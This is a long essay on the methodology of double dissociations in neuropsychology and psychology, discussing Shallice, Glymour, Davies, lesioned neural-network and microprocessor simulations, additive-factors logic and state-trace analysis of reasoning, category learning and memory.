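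Requiring each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other usually works, but it can fail when a score lies close to the boundary of the normal range. Suppose that range starts at 90 per cent. Patient A scores 99 on task I and 89 on task II, while patient B scores 10 and 91, so each is normal on one task and impaired on the other. But the difference between 89 and 91 may be chance. In that case, a single resource can explain the scores if task I needs a lot of it, task II barely needs it, and B has lost more of it than A. Shallice's comparison between the patients excludes this case because B does not score clearly higher than A on task II.

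H.M. and K.F. pass the stricter test. H.M. could repeat six digits and K.F. could not repeat two, but K.F. could learn new material normally and H.M. could not. K.T. and W.B. also pass if K.T. read non-words as people with surface dyslexia typically do. A difference in how much of a single resource the two tasks require does not explain either pair's results.

### Other explanations that remain

Two tasks can pass Shallice's test even if their systems share most of their parts and each has only one part of its own. K.T. and W.B. both had to recognise letters and produce speech, and presumably they used the same components to do so. The double dissociation requires only that something further along differs.

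It does not strictly require even that. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names shapes and uses two modules for every shape. The first handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the reverse. A mild injury to the first module leaves a patient who can name rectangles but not ovals, and a mild injury to the second has the opposite effect. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet neither shape has a module of its own. A researcher could correctly infer two modules from it, but would be wrong to call them the rectangle module and the oval module.

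A third possibility, which Shallice himself raised, is that there are no relevant modules. Brain damage can leave a blind spot in part of the visual field. One patient might see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another might show the reverse. Their scores would pass the strict test even though the mind doesn't have separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. The cells form a continuous map, and the two injuries have damaged different parts of it. A "9-degree module" would be an artifact of the choice of tasks. The same could happen with words or concepts if the brain arranges them in some continuous space. Researchers have produced further examples by damaging artificial networks.

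### Glymour's doubt

Glymour was mainly concerned with the more general question of whether any method would be sure to find the true diagram of the mind, whatever it was, if researchers could study an endless supply of patients and eventually saw the effects of every possible injury. The method had to eventually reach the true diagram and never abandon it, but the researchers did not have to know when they had reached it.

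His simplest case has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the inputs are heard and written words, and the outputs are speaking and writing. The four tasks are then repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a written word aloud and copying it. In one possible mind, all four tasks pass through a single central module. If injuries destroy parts completely, anyone with this mind who can both repeat heard words and copy written ones can do all four tasks, because both inputs, the central module and both outputs must be working. A patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud would therefore refute this arrangement and favour one with an extra part that only reading aloud needs.

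So evidence from patients can rule out some diagrams, but not all. A single module in a diagram might be a chain of two modules through which the same information always passes, and no pattern of lost abilities would reveal this. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub replied that this is harmless, since it only means that we cannot tell whether a module has smaller parts.

Partial damage causes a more serious problem. If reading aloud demands more of the central module than the other three tasks do, a mild injury to that module could remove reading aloud and nothing else. The patient who seemed to refute the single central module would then fit it, and the same explanation works for whichever task a patient has lost. Glymour calls identifying the architecture from these assumptions alone "hopeless", though he does not think the whole field is in vain. Researchers could make progress by finding out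 how much each task demands of each module, but that is hard to measure before they know what the modules are.

Bub had an answer to this too, set out in *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*. He assumed that a single quantity describes each module's state and that performance on every task falls as that quantity falls. Glymour's two shape modules, taken together, break this rule because one injury spares rectangles and another spares ovals. Bub's assumption excludes the example by deciding in advance what a module can be like, so a researcher would need separate evidence that real modules obey it.

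### Davies's reply

Davies thinks Glymour asks too much, because no science has a procedure that leads infallibly from data to the correct theory. Neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation only has to make one theory more credible than another.

He gives the argument a mathematical form. Let T1 be the theory that one system performs both tasks and T2 the theory that each task has its own. Write DD for the finding that two patients show a double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem,

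odds on T2 after the finding = odds on T2 before the finding × Pr(DD | T2) / Pr(DD | T1).

The odds on T2 are the probability of T2 divided by the probability of T1. The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the finding is if T2 is true than if T1 is true.

To illustrate, Davies imagines a brain with two locations, each equally likely to be injured in either patient. If one system does both tasks, he puts the chance of a double dissociation at 0.001. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that they share the whole brain, and then the figure is again 0.001. Otherwise each has its own location. In that case the chance of a double dissociation is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place, which averages to 0.05. Overall, then,

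Pr(DD | T2) = ½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.0255.

The finding is 25.5 times as likely under the two-system theory as under the one-system theory. A researcher who initially thought the one-system theory 100 times more probable should still favor it, but by only about four to one.

This also explains why Teuber was right to care about the site of the damage. If the researcher learns that the injuries are in different places, the 0.05 becomes 0.1 and the ratio rises to 50.5. Coltheart has argued that we cannot use facts about the brain to decide between theories of the mind, because such theories imply nothing about the brain. Davies answers that they imply nothing about patients either until we add assumptions about how the mind depends on the brain. The ratio of 50.5 depends on the assumption that the two systems are in the same places in both patients' brains. If the systems were as likely as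 not to have swapped places in one patient, the ratio would fall back to 25.5.

Researchers can avoid that assumption by disturbing two areas in the same person. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, treat double dissociation as a special case of a broader method in which researchers intervene on the brain as well as on the task. For example, they can use magnetic pulses to briefly disturb one small area and then another. A double dissociation found this way would not require the brain to be modular, the paper adds, since each area might be one point in a larger network. Results from earlier pulse experiments are consistent with this caution. Paulesu and colleagues report that pulses over either Broca's area or the junction that J.B. had lost could impair short-term memory, even though the two areas supposedly have different jobs.

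Davies's defence is convincing as an account of what neuropsychologists can reasonably infer, but his figures make the evidence look stronger than it often is. They apply to two patients chosen without regard to their scores, whereas neuropsychologists look for and publish striking cases. Among 100 patients there are 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a 0.001 chance of showing a double dissociation when one system performs both tasks, about five pairs should show one. Finding one such pair would therefore not be surprising on either theory, and a researcher would have to ask how common such pairs are.

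The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.001. If a single damaged system and two systems sharing the whole brain each produced double dissociations in 2 per cent of pairs, the ratio would drop from 25.5 to 1.75. Researchers cannot estimate the correct figure from patients, because nobody knows beforehand whether the patients' abilities depend on one system or two.

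## Double dissociations in systems without separate modules

Researchers can also test the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules on artificial systems whose structure they know. They can damage such a system, score it on two tasks as if it were a patient, and check whether the inference gives the right structure. They can then repeat the damage many times and count how often a system without a module for each task produces opposite patterns of impairment.

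### A network that reads through meaning

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, misread some words as others with related meanings, such as "forest" as "tree". They usually find abstract words harder to read than concrete ones. One patient, P.W., read 67 per cent of concrete words correctly but only 13 per cent of abstract words. Another patient, C.A.V., had the opposite and much rarer difficulty. He read 55 per cent of abstract words correctly but only 36 per cent of concrete words, and could read "evidence" but not "milk". Each patient did much better than the other on one kind of word, so the pair seems to pass Shallice's stricter test. A researcher might well infer that there is one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

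Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, got the same double dissociation from a network that contains neither module. He and Shallice had built the network to read words aloud by way of their meanings. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning, such as having legs or involving money, and 61 for speech sounds. Signals pass from letters to meaning through ten intermediate units, and from meaning to sound through another ten. The meaning units also exchange signals with ten "clean-up" units. If the letters produce a slightly wrong pattern of meaning, these signals push it towards the meaning of a word the network has learned. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role".

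Plaut then damaged the trained network in two places. Removing connections between the letters and the intermediate units mainly affected abstract words, as P.W.'s injury had. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly affected concrete words, as C.A.V.'s injury had.

The reason is that Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words about 18 features on average and abstract words about five, on the theory that concrete words bring more facts to mind. Suppose that after damage near the letters, "rope" still activates 14 of its 18 features and "role" three of its five. The 14 remaining features leave little doubt about the word, so the clean-up units can restore the other four. Three features identify "role" much less clearly, so this damage affects abstract words more. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain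 organization*, concrete words benefit more from the clean-up connections, and abstract words depend more on the direct route from the letters. Damage to the clean-up connections therefore affects concrete words more.

Plaut and Shallice's network uses both sets of connections to read both concrete and abstract words, but to different degrees, so someone who inferred a separate module for each kind of word would be wrong. The network is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only separate modules can produce a double dissociation. It does not explain why P.W. and C.A.V. read as they did, because the result depends on features that Plaut and Shallice assigned by hand, and the meanings of concrete and abstract words may differ in other ways in real people.

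Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an everyday example. A woman with an injured right hand cannot write on a blackboard, but she can pick fruit with her left hand. A man with injured legs can write on the board from a chair, but he cannot pick fruit. Uninjured people stand and use their right hand for both tasks, yet the two cases form a double dissociation because the tasks differ only in which injury a person can work around.

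### Opposite deficits from damage to one pathway

In Plaut's network, damage to a single pathway could produce either pattern. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that when Plaut removed connections at random from either pathway, some damaged networks did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words. Two patients could therefore have equally large injuries in the same place and still show opposite deficits. Plaut concludes that researchers should be wary of studies of single patients.

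Malharin and colleagues checked whether this also happens in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 units for features of meaning, and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten versions, each from a different random start, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They made ten copies of each version and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients at each level of damage.

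Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage to the first set of connections can produce a double dissociation by itself, and that the second set has partly specialised in concrete words.

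However, their standard for a double dissociation was low. They measured how far the meaning each copy produced was from the correct one, and counted a copy as showing a deficit for one kind of word even if the difference was small. The difference between P.W. and C.A.V. was far clearer.

### Whether the networks are too small

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater objected more generally to evidence of this kind. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, they damaged small networks trained on two tasks, and by 1995 they had concluded that the results would not hold for larger, more realistic networks. In a small network, a single unit can be so important to a task that it acts as a module itself. As they added hidden units (those between input and output), the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, and all the damaged networks lost the same kind of item first.

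Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, offers a way to check whether a network is large enough. A unit adds up the signals it receives, and each signal is the activation of the sending unit multiplied by the weight of the connection. If the signals are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the contribution ratio of signal j is

C = cⱼ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Suppose a unit receives three signals, 5, −4 and 1, which add up to 2. The ratio of the first signal to the total is 2.5. Without that signal, the total would be −3, and the unit would probably give the opposite response. If the unit instead receives 100 signals of 0.02 each, the total is again 2, but the ratio of each signal to the total is only 0.01. Losing one signal lowers the total to 1.98, which hardly matters. The response will fail only after the unit has lost many signals, so it makes little difference which ones the damage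 removes.

Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. With 30 hidden units, many signals had ratios well above 1, but with 100 very few did. He found that reliable results may require tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the network needs to learn the task.

Plaut's network looks small by this standard, with only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up layer. Bullinaria still accepts its main result, because the two damage sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The opposite deficits that followed damage to a single pathway are more doubtful, since a small network could produce them by chance.

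The same concern applies to Malharin and colleagues' network. Its words have at most four letters, so each meaning unit receives at most four signals from the letters, and losing one could matter a lot. Each meaning unit can receive many more signals from other meaning units. Damage to the connections between meaning units gave less variable results and almost no reversals, as Bullinaria and Chater's explanation predicts. Repeating the experiment with each letter represented by many units would test this explanation.

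### Common irregular words and rare regular ones

Bullinaria and Chater also explained which items a large network loses first. When a network learns to pronounce "dint", the changes to its weights also improve its pronunciation of "tint". Learning "pint" makes it slightly worse at "tint", because the same letters need a different vowel. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, and the network learns them sooner and more securely than irregular ones. When Bullinaria and Chater removed units or connections, the irregular words usually failed first.

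A word's frequency also matters, because the network adjusts its weights more often for words that appear more often in training. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that her network for the past tense of verbs lost regular verbs before irregular ones, which seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. But her training data included some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria argues that frequency caused this result, and he reproduced it in his own network by making the irregular items 20 times as common.

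Bullinaria then varied the frequencies and found an exception to his and Chater's conclusion. When irregular items were about 30 times as common as regular ones, light damage mostly removed regular items and heavy damage mostly removed irregular ones. Such a reversal could be a resource artefact, which Shallice's test would exclude. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different relative rates, so the damaged networks did not all fall on one scale from mild to severe. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, he got a network with 100 hidden units and no separate modules to show a strong double dissociation, which passes Shallice's test.

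This result requires a careful balance between frequency and regularity, and between two kinds of damage. Bullinaria suggests that language may provide the first balance, because rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so most of the remaining irregular words are common. Whether this explains any actual pair of patients has to be judged case by case.

Reading networks with a single route probably do not explain both K.T. and W.B. Bullinaria says these networks can imitate K.T.'s trouble with irregular words, but not W.B.'s failure with non-words. Chater concludes from W.B.'s case that one patient can be strong evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce his scores. On this view, researchers should ask which models can produce a pattern, whether it comes from one patient or two.

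### The disagreement over the word "module"

Bullinaria thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the two damage sites in Plaut's model "modules". He suggests researchers would cause less confusion if they described their models and stopped using the word "module".

That is partly right. Plaut was arguing against encapsulated components that each perform one cognitive function, and his network has none. On a looser definition, the clean-up connections might count as a module, because they do a particular job, repairing patterns of meaning, and can fail while the direct route still works. The double dissociation would then have revealed two parts that can fail separately. But calling them the concrete-word module and the abstract-word module would still be a mistake, as it was in Glymour's example of the two modules for naming shapes. A therapist who believed in a concrete-word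 module might concentrate on concrete words, when the patient needs help recovering a meaning from incomplete information.

McClelland and Lupyan give another example in which the names would be wrong. They trained a single network to form the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs, and when undamaged it got all of them right. In one version they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training. In another they left the network intact but made the regular ending, as in "liked", inaudible 60 per cent of the time during training, to imitate a child with a hearing problem.

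| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

The two impaired versions of the network show a strong double dissociation, although regular and irregular verbs depend on the same network. A defender of modules could answer that hearing and grammar are separate systems, and that each version had a problem with one of them. This seems right, but it is different from claiming that regular and irregular verbs have separate systems, as the scores suggest. McClelland and Lupyan also admit that a real hearing problem would probably affect some irregular verbs too, so the contrast in children should be less extreme.

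### Choosing patients from the two ends of a bell curve

Pairs of cases with opposite deficits can also arise by chance, both in damaged networks and among patients. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism. They argue that these were just the two ends of a bell curve of performance across damaged copies of the network.

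Suppose a researcher damages 1,000 copies of a network and subtracts each copy's score on task II from its score on task I. The differences follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score at least 20 points higher on task I than on task II, and about 23 will show the reverse. If she published one case from each end, readers would see a double dissociation, although the full set of copies shows only ordinary variation.

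Such an experiment can serve as a null control for neuropsychology because it estimates how often a single mechanism produces a double dissociation, a figure Davies had to invent for his calculation. If the spread among patients resembled the one in this example, chance could easily explain C.A.V.'s 19-point gap between abstract and concrete words, but could hardly explain P.W.'s 54-point gap. However, the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the network resembles a brain. Bullinaria and Chater's results suggest that the spread would shrink in a larger network, where no single connection matters much, so a small network would make chance seem a better explanation than it is.

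### A working memory with one store

Psychologists also look for double dissociations in healthy people by giving them a second task that interferes with the first. Many believe that working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, has separate stores for words and for locations. In a 2008 experiment by Katherine Guérard and Sébastien Tremblay, people had to remember the order of seven words or of seven dots on a screen. Repeating the letters A to D aloud made them worse at remembering the words but had no significant effect on the dots. Tapping a pattern with one hand affected memory for both, but more so for the dots.

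Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, reproduced these results with a model that has no separate stores for words and locations. It represents each item as a list of features with values of +1 or −1. While a person is trying to remember an item, parts of this list get overwritten. To recall the item, the model compares the damaged list with intact copies in long-term memory. If M of the N features fail to match a copy, the similarity s between them is

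s = e^(−aM/N),

where a is a constant. The probability of choosing a particular copy is its similarity divided by the sum of the similarities of all the candidates.

The second task lowers accuracy by adding its own features to the list. Suppose there are 20 features, two candidates, and a is 30. The damaged list differs from the correct item in six features and from the wrong one in eight, so the model chooses correctly about 95 per cent of the time. If tapping changes one feature so that it matches the wrong item instead of the correct one, the list differs from both candidates in seven features, and the model chooses correctly only half the time.

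To obtain the dissociation, Poirier and colleagues assumed that a second task adds more features when it resembles the first. When they fitted the model to the 2008 results, repeating letters added about seven features, tapping added between three and four, and a match between the tasks added nearly eight more. The model fitted better with the extra features for a match than without them, by a factor of more than 99.

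The model therefore shows that one store is enough to produce the pattern if similar tasks interfere more with each other, but not that people have only one store. Poirier and colleagues compared two versions of their own model and did not fit a model with separate stores, so the factor of 99 is not evidence for either kind of model over the other. They also assumed from the start that verbal tasks share features with each other and that spatial tasks do too. A defender of separate stores could reply that two sets of features with little overlap are close to being two modules. Distinguishing the theories would require a case where they predict different results, such as a verbal and a spatial task that share many features.

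### Damaging a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran early Apple and Atari machines in the 1970s. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its operations, and used the simulation to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, much as researchers now silence single units in language models, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first image of each game.

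Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in 200 cases and only one in 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) If one damaged chip cannot start Donkey Kong but starts Space Invaders, and another does the reverse, the pair shows a perfect double dissociation. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has a transistor for each game.

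No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, since each one helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program might use. A transistor can seem to be specific because, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs it before the first image appears. Another game might need it too, and Space Invaders might need it later. The label therefore depends on which games the researcher tried and how long she ran them.

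Unlike Plaut's network, the chip has clear modules, including registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. The experiment did not reveal them, because every game uses many of these parts together. Jonas and Kording say the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same sum. Disabling larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate some functions, but they do not think that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

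Jonas and Kording accept much of the objection that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains have more redundancy than the chip, they can reorganise after an injury, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But the chip is easier to study in many ways, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and lets researchers record everything. They argue that a method that fails on such a simple machine is unlikely to succeed on a brain.

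Redundancy could make the lesion method work better on brains than on the chip. In the chip, one faulty transistor can stop a game, just as one signal with a high contribution ratio can decide a small network's response. In a brain that spreads each job over many cells, losing one cell would rarely matter, so a large and lasting deficit would be more likely to reflect the loss of something important. But redundancy would not solve the problem of choosing the tasks, because reading a word or remembering a list probably uses many parts of the brain, as a game uses many parts of the chip. Jonas and Kording consider it extremely difficult, and perhaps technically impossible, to find behaviour that requires only one part.

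## Counting mental processes from task performance

In 1969 Saul Sternberg proposed a way to look for separate mental processes using response times alone, without first finding a task that needs only one of them. A researcher makes one task harder in two different ways and checks whether the delay from both together equals the sum of the delays from each alone.

### Delays that add up

In one of Sternberg's tasks, people memorise a short list of digits. They then see a single digit and press one of two buttons to indicate whether it was on the list. Sternberg assumed that people identify the digit, compare it with the list and choose a button, and that each stage ends before the next begins. The response time is then the sum of the stages' durations. A pattern printed over the digit should lengthen the first stage, and a longer list should lengthen the second. If the pattern alone adds 30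 milliseconds and the longer list alone adds 100, the two together should add 130. If two manipulations affect the same stage, there is no particular reason to expect their effects to add up. Sternberg therefore treated additive effects as evidence of separate stages. In practised people, he found that the two effects were close to additive.

This additive-factors method assumes that the stages do not overlap. In 1979 James McClelland examined what happens if they do. In his cascade model, every process works all the time and passes partial results to the next. The output of each process climbs gradually towards a final level, and the person responds when the last output reaches a threshold. If there are two processes and one is much slower than the other, the response time is roughly

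T ≈ s × ln(1 / (1 − c)) + f.

Here s and f are the time constants of the slow and fast processes, the time each takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its final level when its input is steady. The threshold, c, is expressed as a fraction of the last output's final level. Because f is a separate term in the formula, manipulations that slow different processes have nearly additive effects, although neither process waits for the other to finish. If c is 0.5, an exact calculation shows that raising f from 20 to 40 milliseconds delays the response by 22 milliseconds, whether s is 200 or 300 milliseconds.

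Additive effects would still suggest two processes here, but not two stages that run one after the other. Interactions are harder to interpret. A manipulation that weakens the output of the fast process lowers the final level, so the threshold might be 70 per cent of that level instead of 50. With f at 20 milliseconds, this delays the response by 102 milliseconds if s is 200 and by 153 if s is 300. The effect of weakening the fast process therefore depends on the speed of the slow one, and a researcher who followed Sternberg's reasoning would wrongly conclude that both manipulations affect a single stage.

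### Plotting one task against another

Response times have a natural scale because the durations of successive stages add up. Scores such as the percentage of correct answers have no such scale, and this can make one process look like two.

Suppose that scores on two tests depend only on alertness, x. The score is √x on test A and x² on test B. Coffee raises x from 0.09 to 0.25 in tired people and from 0.64 to 0.81 in rested people.

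| Condition | Alertness x | Test A (√x) | Test B (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, no coffee | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Tired, coffee | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Rested, no coffee | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Rested, coffee | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Scores on tests A and B both depend on alertness, which is a latent variable, meaning it isn't observed directly. In tired people, coffee adds 0.20 to the score on test A and about 0.05 to the score on test B. In rested people, it adds 0.10 to A and about 0.25 to B. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the tests depend on different processes and that coffee helps one process in tired people and the other in rested people. This conclusion wrongly assumes that each score rises in proportion to alertness.

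State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, avoids this assumption. The researcher plots scores on one test against scores on the other, with one point for each condition. In the example, all four points lie on the curve B = A⁴. The usual version assumes only that each score is monotonic in the latent variable, meaning the score never changes direction as the variable increases. If both scores rise with one latent variable, a condition with a higher score on test A cannot have a lower score on test B.

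If one condition has the higher score on test A and another has the higher score on test B, no rising curve can pass through both points on a plot of A against B. Such a pair therefore counts against a single latent variable, as do two patients who meet Shallice's stricter criterion.

### Intuition and deliberation

Many psychologists believe that people reason in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. In 2005 Jonathan Evans and a colleague tested this by asking people, with or without time pressure, whether conclusions followed from premises. Some conclusions were valid but hard to believe. For example, if no healthy people are unhappy and some astronauts are unhappy, then some astronauts are not healthy. Under time pressure, people paid more attention to whether a conclusion was believable and less to whether it was valid. It looks as if time pressure suppressed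 deliberation, so people relied on intuition.

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, replotted the results with one point for each of the experiment's four kinds of argument. People accepted invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions least often and valid arguments with believable conclusions most often, and the order of all four kinds was nearly the same with and without time pressure. The points lay very close to one rising curve, so a single latent variable, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain the results.

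Scores contain noise, so the points rarely lie exactly on a rising or falling curve even when there is only one latent variable. Stephens and colleagues used a statistical test that first finds the closest set of points that do lie on such a curve. The test then simulates many experiments with a single latent variable and calculates how often their points are as far from one as the real points were.

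Stephens and colleagues ran 16 such tests on data from nine papers that supporters of the two-process theory had cited as important evidence. The test requires the standard deviation of people's scores, which most of the papers did not report, so they tried values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the 16 tests rejected a single latent variable at 0.10, and none did at 0.20 or 0.30. Similar experiments had average standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25, so the six results remain uncertain. Two of the six came from Wason's card task, which people did with or without a time limit.

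The reanalysis shows that much of the cited evidence depended on assuming that the size of a difference between scores matches the size of the difference in the mind. These results do not establish that people have only one way of reasoning. The 2005 experiment had just four conditions, which gave the points few chances to change order.

Even when one latent variable is enough to explain performance, state-trace analysis cannot identify what that variable is. For example, how strong an argument seems might depend on logic or on something more superficial. When people judge only whether a conclusion is believable, they still tend to rate it as more believable if it follows logically, and some theorists attribute this to an intuitive grasp of logic. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) defend the simpler explanation that people notice whether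 the same statements appear in the premises and the conclusion.

The argument "If a tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared" is invalid, because the premises allow for some other cure, but its statements match. In earlier work, Ghasemi and colleagues had found that people asked to judge believability accepted arguments like this more often than equally invalid arguments whose statements did not match. A quick response that agrees with logic may therefore come from matching, which makes it risky to treat sensitivity to logic as a sign of either intuition or deliberation.

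### Two ways of learning categories

Stephens and colleagues also examined a dispute about how people learn categories. In a typical experiment, people learn from feedback to sort discs whose stripes vary in width and tilt. In a rule-based task, the correct categories follow a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "narrow stripes go in A". In an information-integration task, the correct category depends on a combination of width and tilt that has no simple verbal description. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues proposed in 1998 that people have a separate system for each type of task. In their theory, COVIS, an explicit system relies on working memory to test verbal rules, and a procedural system gradually links what people see to the responses that earn a reward.

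Supporters of COVIS had collected a list of manipulations that affect one task more than the other. Stephens and colleagues reanalysed 63 sets of results from 28 papers on this list and could reject a single latent variable in only 10. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about three rejections in 63 tests, but some sets shared data, so the comparison is rough.

Thirteen of the 63 came from manipulations that supposedly affect the two tasks in different and often opposite ways, so the order of the points should differ between the tasks most often in these cases. Only one of the 13 gave grounds to reject a single latent variable. In that experiment, people were put under pressure by having to reach a target score to earn money for themselves and a partner. They did worse on the rule-based task and better on the information-integration task, as one would expect if worry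 interferes with thinking about rules.

Averaging across people can also make a second latent variable seem necessary when no individual has a second way of learning. Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish encountered this problem in 2010 when following up a finding that a working-memory load disrupts rule-based learning more than information-integration learning. Their results fitted a single curve when they excluded people who had failed to learn the categories, but a second latent variable seemed more necessary when those people were included. In 2012, they varied the delay before feedback, and the results of one of four experiments seemed to require more than one latent variable. Stephens and Kalish later traced this to averaging over different groups of learners.

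Suppose, for example, that everyone who keeps trying improves from 70 to 90 per cent correct on both tasks, and that anyone who gives up scores 50 per cent by guessing. Early in the experiment, without a memory load, everyone is trying and both averages are 70. Later, with a memory load, everyone is still trying on the information-integration task, so its average is 90. But 60 per cent of people have given up on the rule-based task, so its average is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66. One average has risen and the other has fallen, even though people who keep trying improve equally on both tasks. There is a second latent variable here, the share of people who gave up.

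Excluding people who did not learn is also risky. If a memory load disables a separate rule system, the people it affects most may be the ones who fail to learn, so excluding them would remove the evidence for that system. It is better to analyse learners and non-learners separately and explain why the number in each group changes.

### One memory or two

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about recognition memory. Someone who recognises a word from an earlier list may remember seeing it or may just know that it was there. One theory attributes these responses to two processes, recollection and familiarity. Another holds that people say "remember" when a memory is strong and "know" when it is weaker. In 2008 Dunn applied state-trace analysis to experiments that seemed to separate the two responses and found that one latent variable could explain the results. In 2013 Bernhard Staresina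 and colleagues applied the method to brain activity to distinguish the roles of the hippocampus and the neighbouring perirhinal cortex in recognition.

A recent experiment on immediate memory gives better evidence for two latent variables. Bartsch, Mizrak and Oberauer (2026), in *Interactions of working and long-term memory*, showed 50 people lists of two, three, four or six word-picture pairs. They then saw one member of a pair and chose its partner from four options. In one session, the same 12 words and 12 pictures kept returning in new pairs, so memories of old pairs interfered with the current ones. This should mainly disrupt long-term memory. On half the trials, people did arithmetic for 15 seconds before the test, which should mainly disrupt working memory.

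Without the arithmetic, repeating the items reduced accuracy for lists of four and six pairs but not for shorter lists. Without repeated items, the arithmetic reduced accuracy for lists of two pairs but not for lists of four or six, and the result for three was unclear. Accuracy should therefore be higher with only repeated items than with only arithmetic on the shortest lists, and lower on the longest ones. If that reversal is reliable, a single memory strength that raises accuracy at every list length cannot explain it.

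The arithmetic also changed the effect of repeating the items, so that repetition now reduced accuracy at every list length. Bartsch and colleagues suggest that when arithmetic disrupts working memory, people rely on long-term memory even for short lists, and old pairs then interfere. On this account, working memory and long-term memory are distinct but people use them together, so accuracy on an immediate test does not measure working memory alone.

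### What a single curve can show

In *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, Ashby (2019) rejects the reanalysis of category learning on the grounds that a single curve rules out nothing, because a model with any number of latent variables can produce one. For example, suppose that half of the words in a recognition test are old and half are new. Let H be the share of old words that a person calls old, and F the share of new words that she wrongly calls old. Both depend on two latent variables, how well she remembers and how willing she is to answer "old". Yet her proportion of correct answers is (1 + H − F)/2, so plotting it against H − F always gives a straight line.

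Supporters of state-trace analysis accept that this can happen but think a single curve is still informative. The manipulations may have changed only one latent variable, or several in step. Alternatively, the two scores may combine the latent variables in the same way, as in the recognition test. Each possibility narrows down what a model must look like. Researchers can then try other scores or manipulations, and if the points still lie on one curve, coincidence becomes less plausible.

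Ashby also argues that dissociations should be judged together. One toss cannot show that a coin is biased, but 63 heads in a row would be strong evidence that it is. However, the comparison works only if each dissociation is more likely with two systems than with one latent variable. If it is equally likely either way, it multiplies the odds in Davies's calculation by 1, so even 63 such dissociations would leave the odds unchanged.

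Ashby has a partial answer, because COVIS predicted many of the results in advance. It implies that delaying feedback should harm information-integration learning more than rule-based learning, and that a second task occupying working memory should do the reverse. The main single-system rival, the generalized context model, makes no prediction about either. A single latent variable can produce both results, much as coffee had opposite-looking effects in tired and rested people, but it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. COVIS therefore deserves some credit for these predictions, though how much depends on how well a developed single-system theory would have done.

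The two sides also disagree about which theory is simpler. Stephens and colleagues suggest that when one latent variable is enough, researchers may prefer a single-process theory because it is simpler. Ashby replies that statisticians usually measure simplicity by counting a model's adjustable parameters, not its systems. On this measure, a two-system theory that predicts a result without adjusting any parameters is simpler than a one-system theory that must adjust one to fit the result. Ashby is right that counting systems is not the standard way to measure simplicity, but neither measure shows how many systems people have.

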